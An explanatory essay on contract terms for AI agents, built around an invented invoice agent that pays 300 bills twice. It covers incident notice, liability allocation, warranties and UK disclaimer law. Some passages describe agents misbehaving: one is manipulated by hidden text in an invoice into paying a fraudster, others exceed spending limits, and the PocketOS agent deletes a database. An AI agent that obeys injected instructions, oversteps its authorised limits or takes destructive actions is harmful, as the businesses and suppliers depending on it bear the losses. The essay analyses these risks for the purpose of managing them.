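| List of errors | Within 8 hours, the vendor supplies the reference, amount and recipient of every suspect payment |
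| Refund requests | Within 2 working days of receiving the list, the company writes to every affected supplier |

The last two rows are there because neither cloud measure covers money that has left the company. A vendor could meet both objectives by restoring the agent in ten minutes with no data loss, even if the suppliers kept the $1.2 million.

These duties also fall on different parties. The contract with the accounting host should cover the recovery point and history, unless the agent's vendor also runs the ledger. Each party should rehearse its part at least once a year, since a backup that nobody has restored may not work.

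### What the duplicates cost

Suppose the suppliers return 75% of the $1.2 million. The company gets back $900,000 and loses $300,000. It also spends $60,000 ($200 per duplicate) on overtime, an outside accountant and correspondence with suppliers to clean up the errors. Its net loss is $360,000, equal to one and a half years' fees for the agent.

Stopping the agent sooner would have reduced the loss far more than a better clean-up. If the company had stopped it after 12 duplicates, the net loss would have been $14,400 at the same recovery rate and cost per payment. With the slow four-hour halt, the net loss would have been $42,000.

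### Who pays while fault is unclear

On Monday the company and the vendor don't know whether the update, the model or the company's data caused the duplicate payments, and an audit could take weeks. They can't wait that long to seek refunds, because some suppliers will spend the money.

If the contract leaves each side to bear its own costs in the meantime, the buyer bears nearly all of them, because the missing money and the damaged ledger are its own. But few vendors will promise to reverse whatever goes wrong. They don't run the bank or the accounting system, they can't make a supplier return a payment, and the halt may have removed the access they would need to help. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that, generally, those responsible for undoing an action may resist setting up a way to do so, and that checking and approving reversal requests takes labour.

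Vendors' resistance is reasonable when the promise concerns results in someone else's system, but much less so when it concerns their own work. Lander & Rogers expects vendors to refuse blanket liability for how an agent behaves but thinks they may accept liability for neglecting specific duties, such as keeping more up-to-date backups. The invoice vendor could promise to identify the wrong payments, prepare correcting entries and answer suppliers' questions at no charge. The company could give the vendor a temporary login to the ledger for repairs, with permission to draft entries but not to post them or send money.

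A workable compromise on the company's outside costs is for the vendor to advance them up to a cap, and for the two sides to settle up when they know the cause. GSA's clause similarly caps a contractor's liability for the cost of decommissioning a system after termination for cause, according to Will, at 25% of the value of the affected order. A quarter of the company's annual fee would be $60,000, exactly enough to cover the clean-up in this case.

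A vendor could survive this even if the same update affected all its customers, because the advances would total at most a quarter of its annual fees.

If the auditor finds that the company's data caused the problem, the company repays the advance. If the update caused it, the vendor bears the cost. If the records are complete but the cause is still uncertain, the two could split the $60,000 equally. But if the cause is uncertain because the vendor didn't keep the log it had promised, the vendor should bear all of it, because otherwise it would gain from losing the evidence.

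## Notice of incidents

The company found the duplicate payments itself on Monday. If the vendor's monitoring had detected the fault at 10:00 on Saturday, the vendor would have known for nearly two days that money was leaving the company's account, but its standard terms would probably not have required it to tell anyone.

Contracts for hosted software often have a notice clause, but it usually comes from data protection law. Under Article 33 of the GDPR, a vendor that processes personal data for a customer must tell the customer about a *personal data breach* without undue delay. That means a breach of security that leads to the loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. In the invented case, the agent used a valid login to send payments to real suppliers' correct bank accounts. Nobody broke in and no personal data leaked, so a clause copied from breach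 terms wouldn't apply.

Such a clause covers some agent errors. The GDPR's definition includes accidental loss, so if an agent deleted a European company's customer database, as happened to PocketOS's database in the United States, that would normally count, even without an intruder. But if the agent deleted a year of engineering drawings, the vendor would owe no notice.

### What counts as an agent incident

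The contract needs a separate term, *agent incident*, that depends on what the agent did and not on whether security failed. It could cover any event in which the agent:

- takes an out-of-scope action;
- makes an in-scope error, or several with the same apparent cause, above a threshold in the permission schedule;
- takes a manipulated action; or
- would have done one of these if a control, a person or plain luck hadn't prevented it.

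The definition should add that an event counts whether or not anyone breached security or disclosed personal data.

Without a threshold, the notices would soon be useless. If the agent handled 10,000 invoices a year and got 1% of them slightly wrong, for instance by charging stationery to the travel budget, the company would receive 100 notices, about two a week. The accounts manager would probably stop reading them, much as people stop reading approval prompts.

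The threshold also has to add together errors with the same apparent cause, because nobody knows the real cause in the first few hours. None of the 300 duplicate payments would have reached a threshold of $10,000 per payment. With a threshold of $20,000 in total, the fifth duplicate would have reached it after about 48 minutes.

For the invoice agent, the parties could divide events like this:

| Kind of event | Urgent notice | Monthly summary |
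|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope action | Every completed action | None |
| In-scope error | $20,000 or more in total from one apparent cause | Smaller errors |
| Manipulated action | Every completed action | None |
| Near miss | Only luck or an alert employee prevented an event that would have needed urgent notice | A limit or approval gate blocked the action as designed |

Out-of-scope and manipulated actions have no money threshold because a $50 payment to an unapproved firm shows that a control has failed, and the next payment could be much larger. Near misses are harder to classify. An accounts mailbox may receive forged invoices every week, and a forgery that the agent ignores isn't an incident. If the agent tried to follow the forged instructions and the payment service refused, the company isn't in immediate danger, but it should learn that its agent can be fooled.

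### What GSA's 72 hours covers

GSA's AI clause for US federal purchases has a ready-made 72-hour notice deadline, but the event that triggers it changed from draft to draft.

GSA's March draft gave contractors 72 hours after discovering a confirmed or suspected incident, as federal information security law defines the term, to give notice of it. They also had to file a report with CISA, the US cyber security agency, and send daily updates until they had resolved the problem. The legal definition covers events that endanger information or systems "without lawful authority", and violations of security or acceptable-use policies. It might well cover an action outside the agent's scope, but it mostly wouldn't cover an error within that scope, such as a mistaken payment, because the agent had authority to make payments of that kind.

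By June, the 72-hour deadline applied to any known failure to adhere to the clause, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). PubKGroup, which covers government contracting, summarizes this as "72-hour incident notification", which a reader could easily take to include any accident. The final clause narrows the duty further, requiring the contractor to notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of a *material violation of the clause*, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

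A contractor that used government data to train a model without permission would presumably have to report it. If its agent paid 300 bills twice, that alone wouldn't violate a clause about safeguarding data, so the 72-hour reporting deadline wouldn't apply, although other federal security rules might require a report.

The clause's separate duty to report changes that degrade performance comes closer, but it gives the vendor seven days to do so, as Will reports. The vendor could also argue that the duty covers only changes to the model, and in the sample log only the software around the model had changed.

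A private buyer that copies the final 72-hour rule therefore gets the vendor's promise to report its own breaches of contract. That promise is useful, but the March draft is a better model for incident notice. It required notice of suspected as well as confirmed events, and contractors had to report details only "to the extent known at the time". A buyer can use both provisions with its own definition of an agent incident.

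### The parts of the duty

For the invoice agent, the duty might look like this:

| Part | Possible term |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The vendor knows of an agent incident or has reason to suspect one |
| First alert | Within 4 hours, by phone and email, to the people who can disable the agent |
| Contents | What the agent did, since when, whether it is still doing it, the estimated amount, and a named contact |
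| Fuller facts | Within 12 hours, including a list of the affected payments so far |
| Updates | Every 4 hours while the agent is still causing harm, then daily |
| Preservation | All relevant logs, settings and software versions, from the first suspicion until any dispute ends |
| Root-cause report | A preliminary version in 5 working days and a full one in 20 |
| Help with regulators | Answers and documents in time for the buyer's own deadlines |
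| Other customers | The same alert if the vendor finds the fault elsewhere and the buyer's agent may share it |

The trigger for notice deserves the most care. If the notice period starts only when the vendor is "aware" of an incident, the vendor can say it wasn't aware until its engineers confirmed the fault. The European Commission's model clauses for high-risk AI use a better test. A supplier that "considers or has reason to consider" that its system doesn't conform to the clauses must immediately correct it and inform the public buyer. However, the clauses set no deadline for informing the buyer, and an agent can make an expensive mistake while still conforming to them. They also require the supplier to have procedures for reporting serious incidents, but that provision doesn't require reporting to the buyer.

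Under a "reason to suspect" test, an alert from the vendor's own monitoring should start the notice period. This gives the vendor an incentive to monitor less, since it would then have fewer reasons to suspect anything. The contract should therefore also list a few events that the vendor must watch for, such as a second payment of the same amount to the same supplier within 30 days. Some of these payments will be legitimate, like monthly rent, but 60 of them within a few hours on a weekend would be hard to explain.

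GSA's March draft required a notice to include the nature and scope of the incident, the data potentially affected, the immediate steps taken, a timeline for resolving it and measures to prevent another. This list is reasonable for a data breach, where the intruder may have left long before anyone noticed, but it omits the most urgent fact about an agent, which is whether it is still acting. The draft also required contractors to preserve logs and forensic images, which are exact copies of the affected systems. For an agent, the equivalent of a forensic image is a copy of the version and settings that were running at the time.

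Vendors may worry, with some reason, that the buyer could use the root-cause report against them in court. In litigation over the 2019 breach at Capital One, a US federal court ordered the bank to hand over a consultant's report on the cause. The bank had argued that the report was protected because lawyers had commissioned it for the litigation, but the court found that the bank would have wanted a similar report anyway. The contract can reduce this worry by limiting the report to facts and stating that a notice isn't an admission of liability. It shouldn't let the vendor withhold facts on the ground that its lawyers collected them.

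The duty to warn about other customers' incidents could prevent more harm than any other part of the notice clause. Eleven days before PocketOS lost its database, another Railway customer had lost a volume the same way. A warning might have led PocketOS to check what its token could do. But Railway's employee had described the deletion as working as documented, so a duty to report "faults" or "defects" might not have applied. The duty should cover harm of the same kind at another customer, even if the vendor thinks its product worked correctly. The vendor can leave out the other customer's name.

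### The buyer's own deadlines

The buyer must also report some incidents to a regulator or to investors, and may need information from the vendor to do so.

| Law | What must be reported, and by whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | Personal data breaches, by the organisation that decides how to use the data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours after becoming aware |
| NIS2 Directive, Article 23 | Significant incidents, by medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health | Early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware, fuller notice within 72 hours, final report a month after that notice |
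| DORA, Article 19 | Major technology incidents, by financial firms | Within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major and 24 hours of becoming aware; an intermediate report 72 hours after the first; a final report a month later |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents, by providers of high-risk systems | Generally 15 days after becoming aware; 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
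| US securities rule, Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Material cybersecurity incidents, by listed companies | 4 business days after deciding that the incident is material |

NIS2 is the EU's main cyber security law, and each member state implements it through its own legislation. Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider, usually the vendor, to meet the reporting deadline. But under Article 26, a buyer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities.

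The July 2026 amendment to the AI Act didn't change the deadlines in the other three EU laws, but it postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Article 73 depends on those rules, so it will have little practical effect before December 2027. In November 2025, the Commission separately proposed extending the GDPR deadline to 96 hours and limiting it to breaches likely to put people at high risk. Buyers should check the status of that proposal before writing 72 hours into a multi-year contract.

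The $1.2 million of duplicate payments probably wouldn't trigger any of these duties for an ordinary manufacturer. The US Securities and Exchange Commission said when it adopted its rule in 2023 that an accidental event can be a cybersecurity incident, but the event would still have to be material to investors, and for most listed companies $1.2 million isn't. A bank using the same agent would have more reason to worry, because costs above €100,000 are one of the tests for a major incident under DORA, though meeting that test alone isn't enough.

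### Working back to the vendor's deadline

Legal deadlines for reporting an incident often start when the buyer becomes aware of it, so the buyer doesn't necessarily lose reporting time if the vendor says nothing. European data protection authorities, for example, treat an organisation as aware of a breach at its processor once the processor has told it. But the buyer may find out some other way, perhaps from an alert on its own copy of the action log, and then have to report an incident that only the vendor can explain.

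Suppose a bank covered by DORA learns of the duplicates at 10:00 on Saturday and they turn out to be a major incident. It must report by 10:00 on Sunday at the latest. If the bank needs six hours to gather its decision-makers on a weekend and another six to classify the incident and write the report, the vendor has 24 − 6 − 6 = 12 hours to supply the facts. If the vendor needs four of those hours to check information from its model provider, the provider has eight. The bank should replace these guesses with times from a rehearsal. A vendor that promises notice within 72 hours could meet that deadline and still leave the bank two days late.

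The rate of loss may require a shorter deadline. In the hypothetical case, the agent has no daily limit and pays out $25,000 an hour from 00:00 on Saturday. By 10:00, when the vendor's monitoring detects the fault, the agent has paid out $250,000. If the company is willing to risk at most another $100,000, it needs to be notified and have the agent stopped within the next four hours.

The table assumes that the agent stops as soon as the notice arrives. The net loss again assumes that suppliers return 75% of the money and that each duplicate costs $200 to clean up.

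| Notice after detection | When it arrives | Already paid | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Saturday, 11:00 | $275,000 | $82,500 |
| 4 hours | Saturday, 14:00 | $350,000 | $105,000 |
| 24 hours | Sunday, 10:00 | $850,000 | $255,000 |
| 72 hours | Tuesday, 10:00 | $1,200,000 | $360,000 |

A notice after 72 hours arrives when all the money has gone, a day after the accounts manager has found the problem. Compared with that, the four-hour notice prevents $850,000 of wrong payments and reduces the net loss by $255,000, slightly more than the agent's annual fee.

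The wording of a notice clause can easily delay notice of an incident. A deadline of "four business hours" that starts on Saturday morning would expire around lunchtime on Monday. Many contracts also have a general clause that requires formal notices to go to the legal department, where nobody may read them until Monday either. The incident clause should override that general clause and require a phone call to the people who can disable the agent.

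### Objections to short deadlines

Vendors mainly object that they know very little after four hours. An alert may be false, the first estimate of the damage is often wrong, and the engineers who could write a good notice are the ones who should be fixing the fault. A vendor with 100 customers on the same version may also get 100 worried phone calls before it knows whether more than one customer has a problem.

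The usual approach is *staged notice*, which NIS2 and DORA already use. The first alert can be two sentences long: "Your agent may have been paying invoices twice since midnight. It is still running." The vendor sends fuller facts after 12 hours and explains the cause days later. It should be free to correct an honest first estimate without penalty. Software can send the first alert automatically, so the engineers can keep working.

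Staging the notice doesn't solve the problem of false alarms. If the vendor has to report every suspicion within four hours, it may set its monitoring threshold so high that the software hardly ever raises an alert. Letting the vendor use part of the four hours to check an alert seems a fair compromise. If it can't rule out an incident by the end of that period, it should send the notice anyway.

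Vendors also depend on their suppliers. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement asked GSA to hold contractors to a standard of commercially reasonable efforts when they need information from a model provider. That standard is reasonable for a root-cause report, since a vendor can't explain a change that only the provider has seen. It is a poor excuse for a late first alert, because the vendor can see from its own records that the agent is paying old bills.

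A small vendor may have nobody on duty at the weekend, and a promise of fast notice that it can't keep won't help the buyer. If the payment service had enforced the sample schedule's limit of $150,000 a day, the agent would have stopped paying at 06:00 on Saturday and been unable to start again until midnight. The loss would then have been no larger with notice at 22:00, twelve hours after detection, than with notice at 10:05. A buyer whose payment service enforces such a limit can give the vendor more time to send notice, perhaps in return for a lower fee.

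## Which party answers for which error

Early notice reduces a loss but doesn't determine who bears it. In the invented case, the company loses a net $105,000 if the vendor raises the alarm within four hours of detecting the fault, and $360,000 if nobody stops the agent all weekend. The contract can leave the loss with the company, move it to the vendor or divide it, and a fair division depends on the kind of error.

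### Four ways to allocate a loss

Most vendors' standard terms make the customer liable for all of the agent's errors. Clifford Chance sees a contradiction in this, because the vendor largely controls whether the agent keeps to the customer's permissions, yet the customer is liable if the agent breaks the law. Vendors can answer that the customer chose to rely on the product. Farrer & Co's *Liability for AI in the supply chain* gives that argument some support, warning that an organisation that uses off-the-shelf AI for business-critical decisions may appear responsible for its own losses.

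A contract could instead make the vendor liable for every error. The usual argument for this comes from a 1944 California case about an exploding bottle, in which Justice Roger Traynor reasoned that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among its customers. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of how mock jurors divide fault, finds that his reasoning extends to most companies that train and deploy AI. The argument fits business buyers less well, because a company chooses its own payment limits, whereas the waitress hurt by the bottle had no way to make it safer.

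Many lawyers prefer a rule between these extremes, in which each party bears the losses it controls. Olga Mack adds that a party should be able to see what the system is doing before it accepts responsibility. She recommends that buyers map who controls what before they negotiate any clause. Typically, the vendor controls the guardrails and updates, and the customer controls the instructions and the connected systems. *Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic analysis of agents that work through people's online accounts, makes the agent's provider responsible for out-of-scope actions, missing logs and ignored revocations. It makes the account holder responsible for fraudulent instructions and for knowingly overriding required warnings. Neither list clearly covers an honest in-scope error, such as paying a bill twice.

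Under a narrower rule, the vendor pays only if it fails to apply a safeguard defined in the contract. Lander & Rogers expects contracts to move this way because cybersecurity contracts already have. A vendor can't guarantee that its systems will never be broken into, but it can promise to require a second proof of identity at every login and to pay if it doesn't.

The four rules give different results for the invoice agent:

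| Error | Buyer bears all | Vendor bears all | Each bears what it controls | Vendor bears breaches of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-scope error: the agent pays 300 bills twice | Buyer | Vendor | Vendor if its update was the cause, buyer if its data was | Vendor if an agreed duplicate check failed, otherwise buyer |
| Out-of-scope action: the agent pays $14,000 despite a $10,000 limit | Buyer | Vendor | Whoever ran the system that should have enforced the limit | Vendor if it had promised to enforce the limit, otherwise buyer |
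| Manipulated action: hidden text in an invoice diverts $8,000 to a fraudster | Buyer | Vendor | Open to dispute, since the vendor controls the agent's defences and the buyer controls the mailbox | Vendor if it omitted an agreed defence, otherwise buyer |
| Misconfiguration: an employee sets the limit at $100,000 by mistake, and the agent pays $60,000 on a $6,000 bill | Buyer | Vendor | Buyer | Buyer, unless the vendor had agreed to block such a setting |

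Rules that hold one party responsible for every error are easy to apply because nobody has to investigate the cause. They also produce the least sensible results, such as making the buyer pay for a faulty update or the vendor pay for a customer's typing error.

### Preventing losses at the lowest cost

The economic case for dividing liability comes from Steven Shavell's work on accident law, which Darapaneni and colleagues apply to AI agents. A loss should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm most cheaply, because that party will then have a reason to do it.

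Suppose each customer would have a failure like the duplicate payments once every ten years. At $360,000 per failure, that costs each customer an average of $36,000 a year. The vendor might be able to test every update against old invoices for $50,000 a year, or $500 for each of its 100 customers. If every customer built its own duplicate check for $15,000 a year, together they would spend $1.5 million a year. The vendor can prevent this error for much less than its customers can. But if the customers bear the whole loss, the vendor saves $50,000 a year by skipping the tests and risks only its reputation.

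Making the vendor pay for everything would weaken the customer's incentives instead. A limit of $150,000 a day costs the company almost nothing and would have cut its net loss to $90,000 (a quarter of $300,000, plus $200 for each of 75 payments). A company that expected a full refund from its vendor would have little reason to set that limit.

Each party therefore has a precaution worth taking, and Darapaneni and colleagues warn that a party with no exposure will probably invest too little in precautions. Liability for breach of defined safeguards can, in theory, motivate both parties. The vendor runs the agreed tests because it pays if it doesn't, and the company sets the daily limit because it bears the remaining losses.

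### When control is shared or hidden

This reasoning works only if somebody can tell afterwards who took which precaution, and whether it would have helped.

Suppose the vendor's update adds a prefix to an invoice number only when the customer has left a certain field blank in its supplier list. Both parties could have prevented the loss, the vendor by testing blank fields and the customer by filling them in, so a rule based on control doesn't settle who pays.

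*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026), a legal analysis, argues that rules that attribute an outcome to one party fail when human and AI contributions are closely entangled. Blame may then fall on the nearest human, however little that person controlled. In an accounts department, this would probably be the manager who clicked "approve". The paper recommends protecting parties that followed a careful process and dividing responsibility proportionally. This protection is fair to a careful vendor, but someone still has to bear the loss, and the buyer may have been just as careful.

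Reed and colleagues observe that regulation can discourage firms from monitoring their AI, since close monitoring produces evidence against them and minimal monitoring lets them plausibly claim ignorance. A contract that made the vendor liable only for faults it knew about would have the same effect. Requiring defined safeguards works better, because an auditor can check whether the vendor ran a test. But a vendor may do everything on the list and still ignore an obvious danger that the list omits.

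For a finished product like the invoice agent, a combination seems fairer than any single rule. The vendor would pay for breaches of the permission schedule and agreed safeguards. It would also pay for losses traced to its own updates, even careful ones, because it alone decides what to release and when. The buyer would bear losses from its own settings and data, and from ordinary errors up to an agreed rate, as it would with its own clerks. If complete records show that both parties contributed, or can't separate their contributions, they would split the loss equally. This is crude, but it is predictable and gives both sides a reason to prevent losses. A firm that sells a toolkit could fairly refuse to cover losses from its updates, since it has never seen the workflows its customers have built.

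The contract needs a separate term for actions that an attacker tricks the agent into taking. The vendor can test defences against hidden text more cheaply than any buyer because it can test once for all its customers. But no vendor can honestly promise to stop every new trick. The contract could list the kinds of attack that the agent must resist, such as hidden instructions and false changes of bank details. The vendor would pay for losses from a listed attack, and the buyer would bear losses from a new kind of attack unless an agreed limit also failed. This term should take priority when the manipulated action also appears to be a permitted kind of payment.

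The buyer and the vendor sometimes share the fault for a misconfiguration. Railway conceded that its screens made the most powerful token the easiest to choose. A vendor designs the settings page and can easily ask for a second confirmation when someone multiplies a limit by ten. A vendor that agreed to ask for that confirmation and didn't should share the loss.

### Warranties for a system that sometimes errs

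A vendor can make promises about how often its agent errs on an agreed test, whether the agent keeps to the permission schedule, and whether the safeguards work, but it cannot honestly warrant that the agent will never make a mistake.

**Error rate on an agreed test.** The parties choose a set of past invoices, agree on the correct treatment of each, and count the agent's mistakes. If the vendor warrants an error rate of 0.5%, an agent that exactly meets the warranty will average 10 errors on a test of 2,000 invoices, but will sometimes make more by chance. If the test allows up to 16 errors, that agent will fail only about 3% of the time, but an agent with twice the warranted error rate will still pass about one time in five. A test of 10,000 invoices that allows up to 65 errors would almost always distinguish the two agents, so a buyer with enough old invoices should ask for the larger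 test.

The vendor should repeat the test after each update. Even then, the result is little help in predicting a single fault that causes hundreds of errors at once. A separate promise about results in use would cover such a fault. Vorys gives the accuracy of charges on a company's invoices as one possible measure. At 10,000 invoices a year, a warranted error rate of 0.5% allows 50 errors. The duplicate payments would have used up that allowance six times over in one weekend.

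**Conformity to the permission schedule.** Vorys suggests that the vendor promise to configure and operate its service so that the agent "cannot knowingly exceed" its authorisation, monetary limit, data access or approval requirements. The promise is useful except for the word "knowingly". If an agent with a $10,000 limit reads an invoice for £9,500 as $9,500 and pays it in pounds, the payment is well over the limit, but the vendor could argue that the agent didn't know that. A payment service can enforce a limit regardless of what the agent knows, so the buyer should strike the word.

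**Operation of safeguards.** The warranty should describe what the safeguard achieves. In the sample log, the duplicate check ran but missed the earlier payment because of the added prefix. A vendor that had warranted only to run a duplicate check on every invoice would still have met its warranty, because the check ran all 300 times. The vendor should warrant that the check will block a second payment of the same invoice, even if the formatting of the invoice number has changed.

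A vendor can reasonably attach conditions to all three, for example that the buyer uses the agent for its intended purpose and doesn't disable the safeguards. It shouldn't make them depend on the buyer reviewing every action.

### An indemnity for unauthorised actions

A buyer claiming under a warranty generally has to prove a breach and a legally foreseeable loss. An indemnity can be simpler to claim on and can cover a wider range of costs, but vendors seldom offer one for an agent's actions. Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law* reports that AI vendors have been reluctant to cover customers' use of their products beyond basic intellectual property protection. That protection doesn't help a buyer whose agent sends wrong orders to suppliers or unfairly rejects job applicants, two of Clifford Chance's examples.

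Vorys has published wording that goes further, under which the provider would indemnify, defend and hold the customer harmless against claims, losses, damages, regulatory penalties and expenses connected with "an unauthorized AI Agent action". This applies only if the action was caused by the provider's breach of any commitment in the agreement or by a "failure of Provider-controlled authorization safeguards".

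The second cause is valuable because it doesn't require a breach. If the vendor's spending limit fails for a reason nobody could have foreseen, the vendor still pays.

The most important gap is that the wording doesn't define "unauthorized". The duplicates were in-scope errors under the invented company's short permission schedule, so the vendor would argue that they were authorised and the indemnity doesn't apply. If the schedule had allowed payment only "once per invoice", every duplicate would have been unauthorised, and the failed duplicate check would have been the cause. Adding that limit could therefore move a $360,000 loss from the buyer to the vendor.

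In the same note, Vorys sorts an agent's actions into those it may execute alone, those it may only recommend, those that need human approval, and those it may never take. The buyer could define an unauthorised action as any action the agent executes outside the first category, unless a person has given the required approval. That would make the indemnity precise, but it would not cover errors the agent makes within its authority. A buyer that wants protection against those errors needs to name the ones it fears most, such as duplicate payments.

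The wording also covers only safeguards that the provider controls, so it may not help if the limit was in the buyer's own payment service. It may not cover an action caused by manipulating the agent if the contract didn't require a defence against that kind of attack. It mentions "losses", but some US courts presume that an indemnity covers only claims by outsiders unless the contract clearly says otherwise. The contract should therefore state that the indemnity covers the buyer's own losses, even if no one else makes a claim.

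A vendor would probably try to narrow the wording in several places:

| Vorys wording | Vendor's likely change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Losses "arising out of or relating to" the action | Losses directly caused by the action | The buyer may have to bear its clean-up costs |
| Claims, losses, penalties and expenses | Claims by third parties only | The buyer's own $360,000 is no longer covered |
| Breach of "any of its commitments" | Material breach of the permission schedule | A late notice or missing log no longer counts |
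| Failure of a safeguard | Negligent failure of a safeguard listed in an annex | The buyer has to prove carelessness |
| No exceptions | Exceptions for the buyer's settings and data, outside systems, manipulated inputs and approved actions | Most disputed cases fall into an exception |

It is fair for the vendor's indemnity to have an exception for the buyer's own settings, but not a general exception for manipulated inputs, because the vendor controls many of the defences. If the indemnity doesn't apply "where" the buyer's data contributed to the error, one blank field in that data could cancel the whole claim. If the wording is "to the extent that" instead, the blank field only reduces the amount.

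The law sometimes makes an indemnity unenforceable. PLUS (2026), an association for the professional liability insurance industry, cites US rulings that reject indemnity claims for breaches of the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing. Some courts allow claims for contribution, in which another wrongdoer pays only its own share. A landlord whose AI agent unlawfully rejected tenants might therefore be unable to pass the whole cost to the vendor, however well the indemnity clause was written.

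### Proving the cause

A party that claims money under a contract normally has to prove its case. The company would need to show that the vendor broke a promise, that the breach caused the second payments, and how much it lost.

In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group promoting the use of English law for technology, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement written by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. The statement doesn't bind courts, but judges may well read it. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the taskforce expects contracts to be the main way of allocating liability along the AI supply chain, with negligence filling the gaps.

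Under the ordinary test of causation, a breach caused a loss if the loss would not have happened without it. With AI, that can be hard to establish if nobody kept the inputs or if the model's behaviour varies. According to the statement, experiments can help, including simulations that compare different inputs or guardrails. This supports a contractual right to have the vendor rerun a disputed step.

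A vendor might argue that the agent's own unpredictable decision was the real cause. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) describes the statement's response to this argument, a comparison between an autonomous AI and a child. A child's limited autonomy usually doesn't break the chain of causation, even when the child acts deliberately.

Missing records may also count against the party that should have kept them. In *Keefe v. Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), a seaman had lost his hearing, and the shipping company had failed to measure the noise to which it exposed him. The Court of Appeal held that when a defendant's own breach of duty has made a claim hard to prove, judges should view the claimant's evidence benevolently and the defendant's critically. Mandagere reports that the legal statement would apply this to a developer that failed to record certain inputs it should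 have recorded.

The principle has two limits that matter to a buyer. It depends on a duty to keep the records, so a company whose contract never mentions logs may get no benefit from it. It also doesn't reverse the burden of proof, so the company still needs some evidence, though a court may be generous if that evidence is weak.

The contract can also set the consequence of a missing record: "If a party fails to deliver a record that this agreement requires it to keep, the court will presume that the record would have supported the other party, unless the first party proves otherwise." The presumption should cover only the missing facts. If the vendor lost one hour of Sunday's log, the presumption would apply to about six payments, or $25,000, rather than the whole weekend. It should also apply to the buyer, which could otherwise delete the history of its own settings without consequence.

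If both sides were careless, the buyer's damages depend partly on the form of the vendor's promise. According to the legal statement, an English court can reduce damages in negligence if the buyer ignored instructions or failed to intervene as errors emerged. English courts generally don't do so for breach of a strict promise, one that doesn't depend on how careful the vendor was. A vendor that warrants that no payment will exceed $10,000 will therefore want a clause reducing its liability if the buyer contributed to the loss. The buyer should probably agree, because the vendor may otherwise refuse to give the strict promise.

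Negligence law may give limited help to a buyer whose contract is silent. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* explains the statement's view that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. A developer that has updated its software to deal with risks may also be more likely to owe a duty of care. A&O Shearman finds this somewhat surprising because it seems to penalise conscientious vendors, but thinks the risk of claims for failing to update will outweigh the risk created by updating. Model developers are less exposed because it is harder to show that they could have foreseen a particular use of a general-purpose model. That leaves the vendor in what A&O Shearman calls the "squeezed middle", liable to its customers but unable to recover from its own supplier.

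### Limits on disclaimers

Courts seldom rewrite a bargain between two companies. Pinsent Masons describes the exceptions as limited, giving as one example a serious inequality in bargaining power that leads to unreasonable terms. But UK law does restrict how far a business can disclaim liability, mainly through the *Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977*, and its rules differ according to what the vendor is trying to exclude. For England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the main ones are these:

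| Section | Rule | Consequence for an agent contract |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Nobody can exclude liability for death or injury caused by negligence. Exclusions for other negligent loss must be reasonable. | The vendor has to justify a term excluding liability for a carelessly tested update |
| 3 | A business using its own written standard terms can limit liability for breach of contract only if the limit is reasonable. | A cap or exclusion in the vendor's standard form has to pass this test |
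| 11 | The party relying on the term must prove that it was reasonable when the parties made the contract. | The size of the eventual loss doesn't decide the matter |
| 13 | The Act also catches onerous conditions on claims and terms that exclude rules of evidence. | A seven-day deadline for claims, or a term making the vendor's log conclusive, may need justification |

Section 3, which has no outstanding amendments, matters most for a buyer that signed a vendor's standard form. It restricts what a vendor can exclude when the vendor is in breach, so it is less useful if the vendor promised very little. A vendor that never warranted any level of accuracy may not be in breach when errors occur. The buyer can then argue that the vendor claimed a right to deliver something substantially different from what the buyer reasonably expected, which section 3 also restricts. The buyer can also rely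 on section 2, because even a term that tries to remove the duty of reasonable care has to be reasonable.

Negotiation can weaken the buyer's position under section 3, which protects only a party that deals on the other's written standard terms. If the parties substantially rewrite the vendor's form, a court may decide that it no longer counts as the vendor's standard terms. Adding a single page on agents probably wouldn't have that effect, but a buyer shouldn't give up a strong express promise in the hope that the Act will give better protection.

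Sections 2 and 3 of the Act don't apply if English law governs a contract only because the parties chose it. If a German company buys from a US vendor under English law, those sections may therefore not protect it. The Act still applies despite a choice of foreign law if the vendor imposed that choice wholly or mainly to evade it. The Act's exception for international contracts concerns goods, so it probably doesn't cover an agent that runs on the vendor's servers.

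German courts can strike down unfair standard terms even between businesses. US courts generally enforce clear disclaimers between companies, with exceptions for unconscionable terms and, in many states, for gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. The hypothetical company would have a harder time challenging its vendor's terms in most US states than in England.

### Why product liability law rarely helps

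The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products even without proof of negligence, and it expressly treats software as a product. DataGuidance notes that the directive's introduction counts AI system developers as manufacturers. Member states implement the directive through their own laws. It applies to products first sold or put into service from December 9, 2026, a start date that the EU corrected in May 2026.

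The directive compensates only natural persons, meaning human beings, so a company with a defective agent can't claim under it. It covers death and injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data, but excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. The invented company has no claim, both because it isn't a human being and because money sent to the wrong place isn't damaged property. PocketOS couldn't have used the directive for its deleted database either. A self-employed designer might have a claim if an agent wiped her family photographs, but not if it wiped her clients' files.

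UK law is narrower still. A&O Shearman reports that the Consumer Protection Act 1987 generally covers AI only as part of a physical product, though the Law Commission has said it will review how the law treats pure software.

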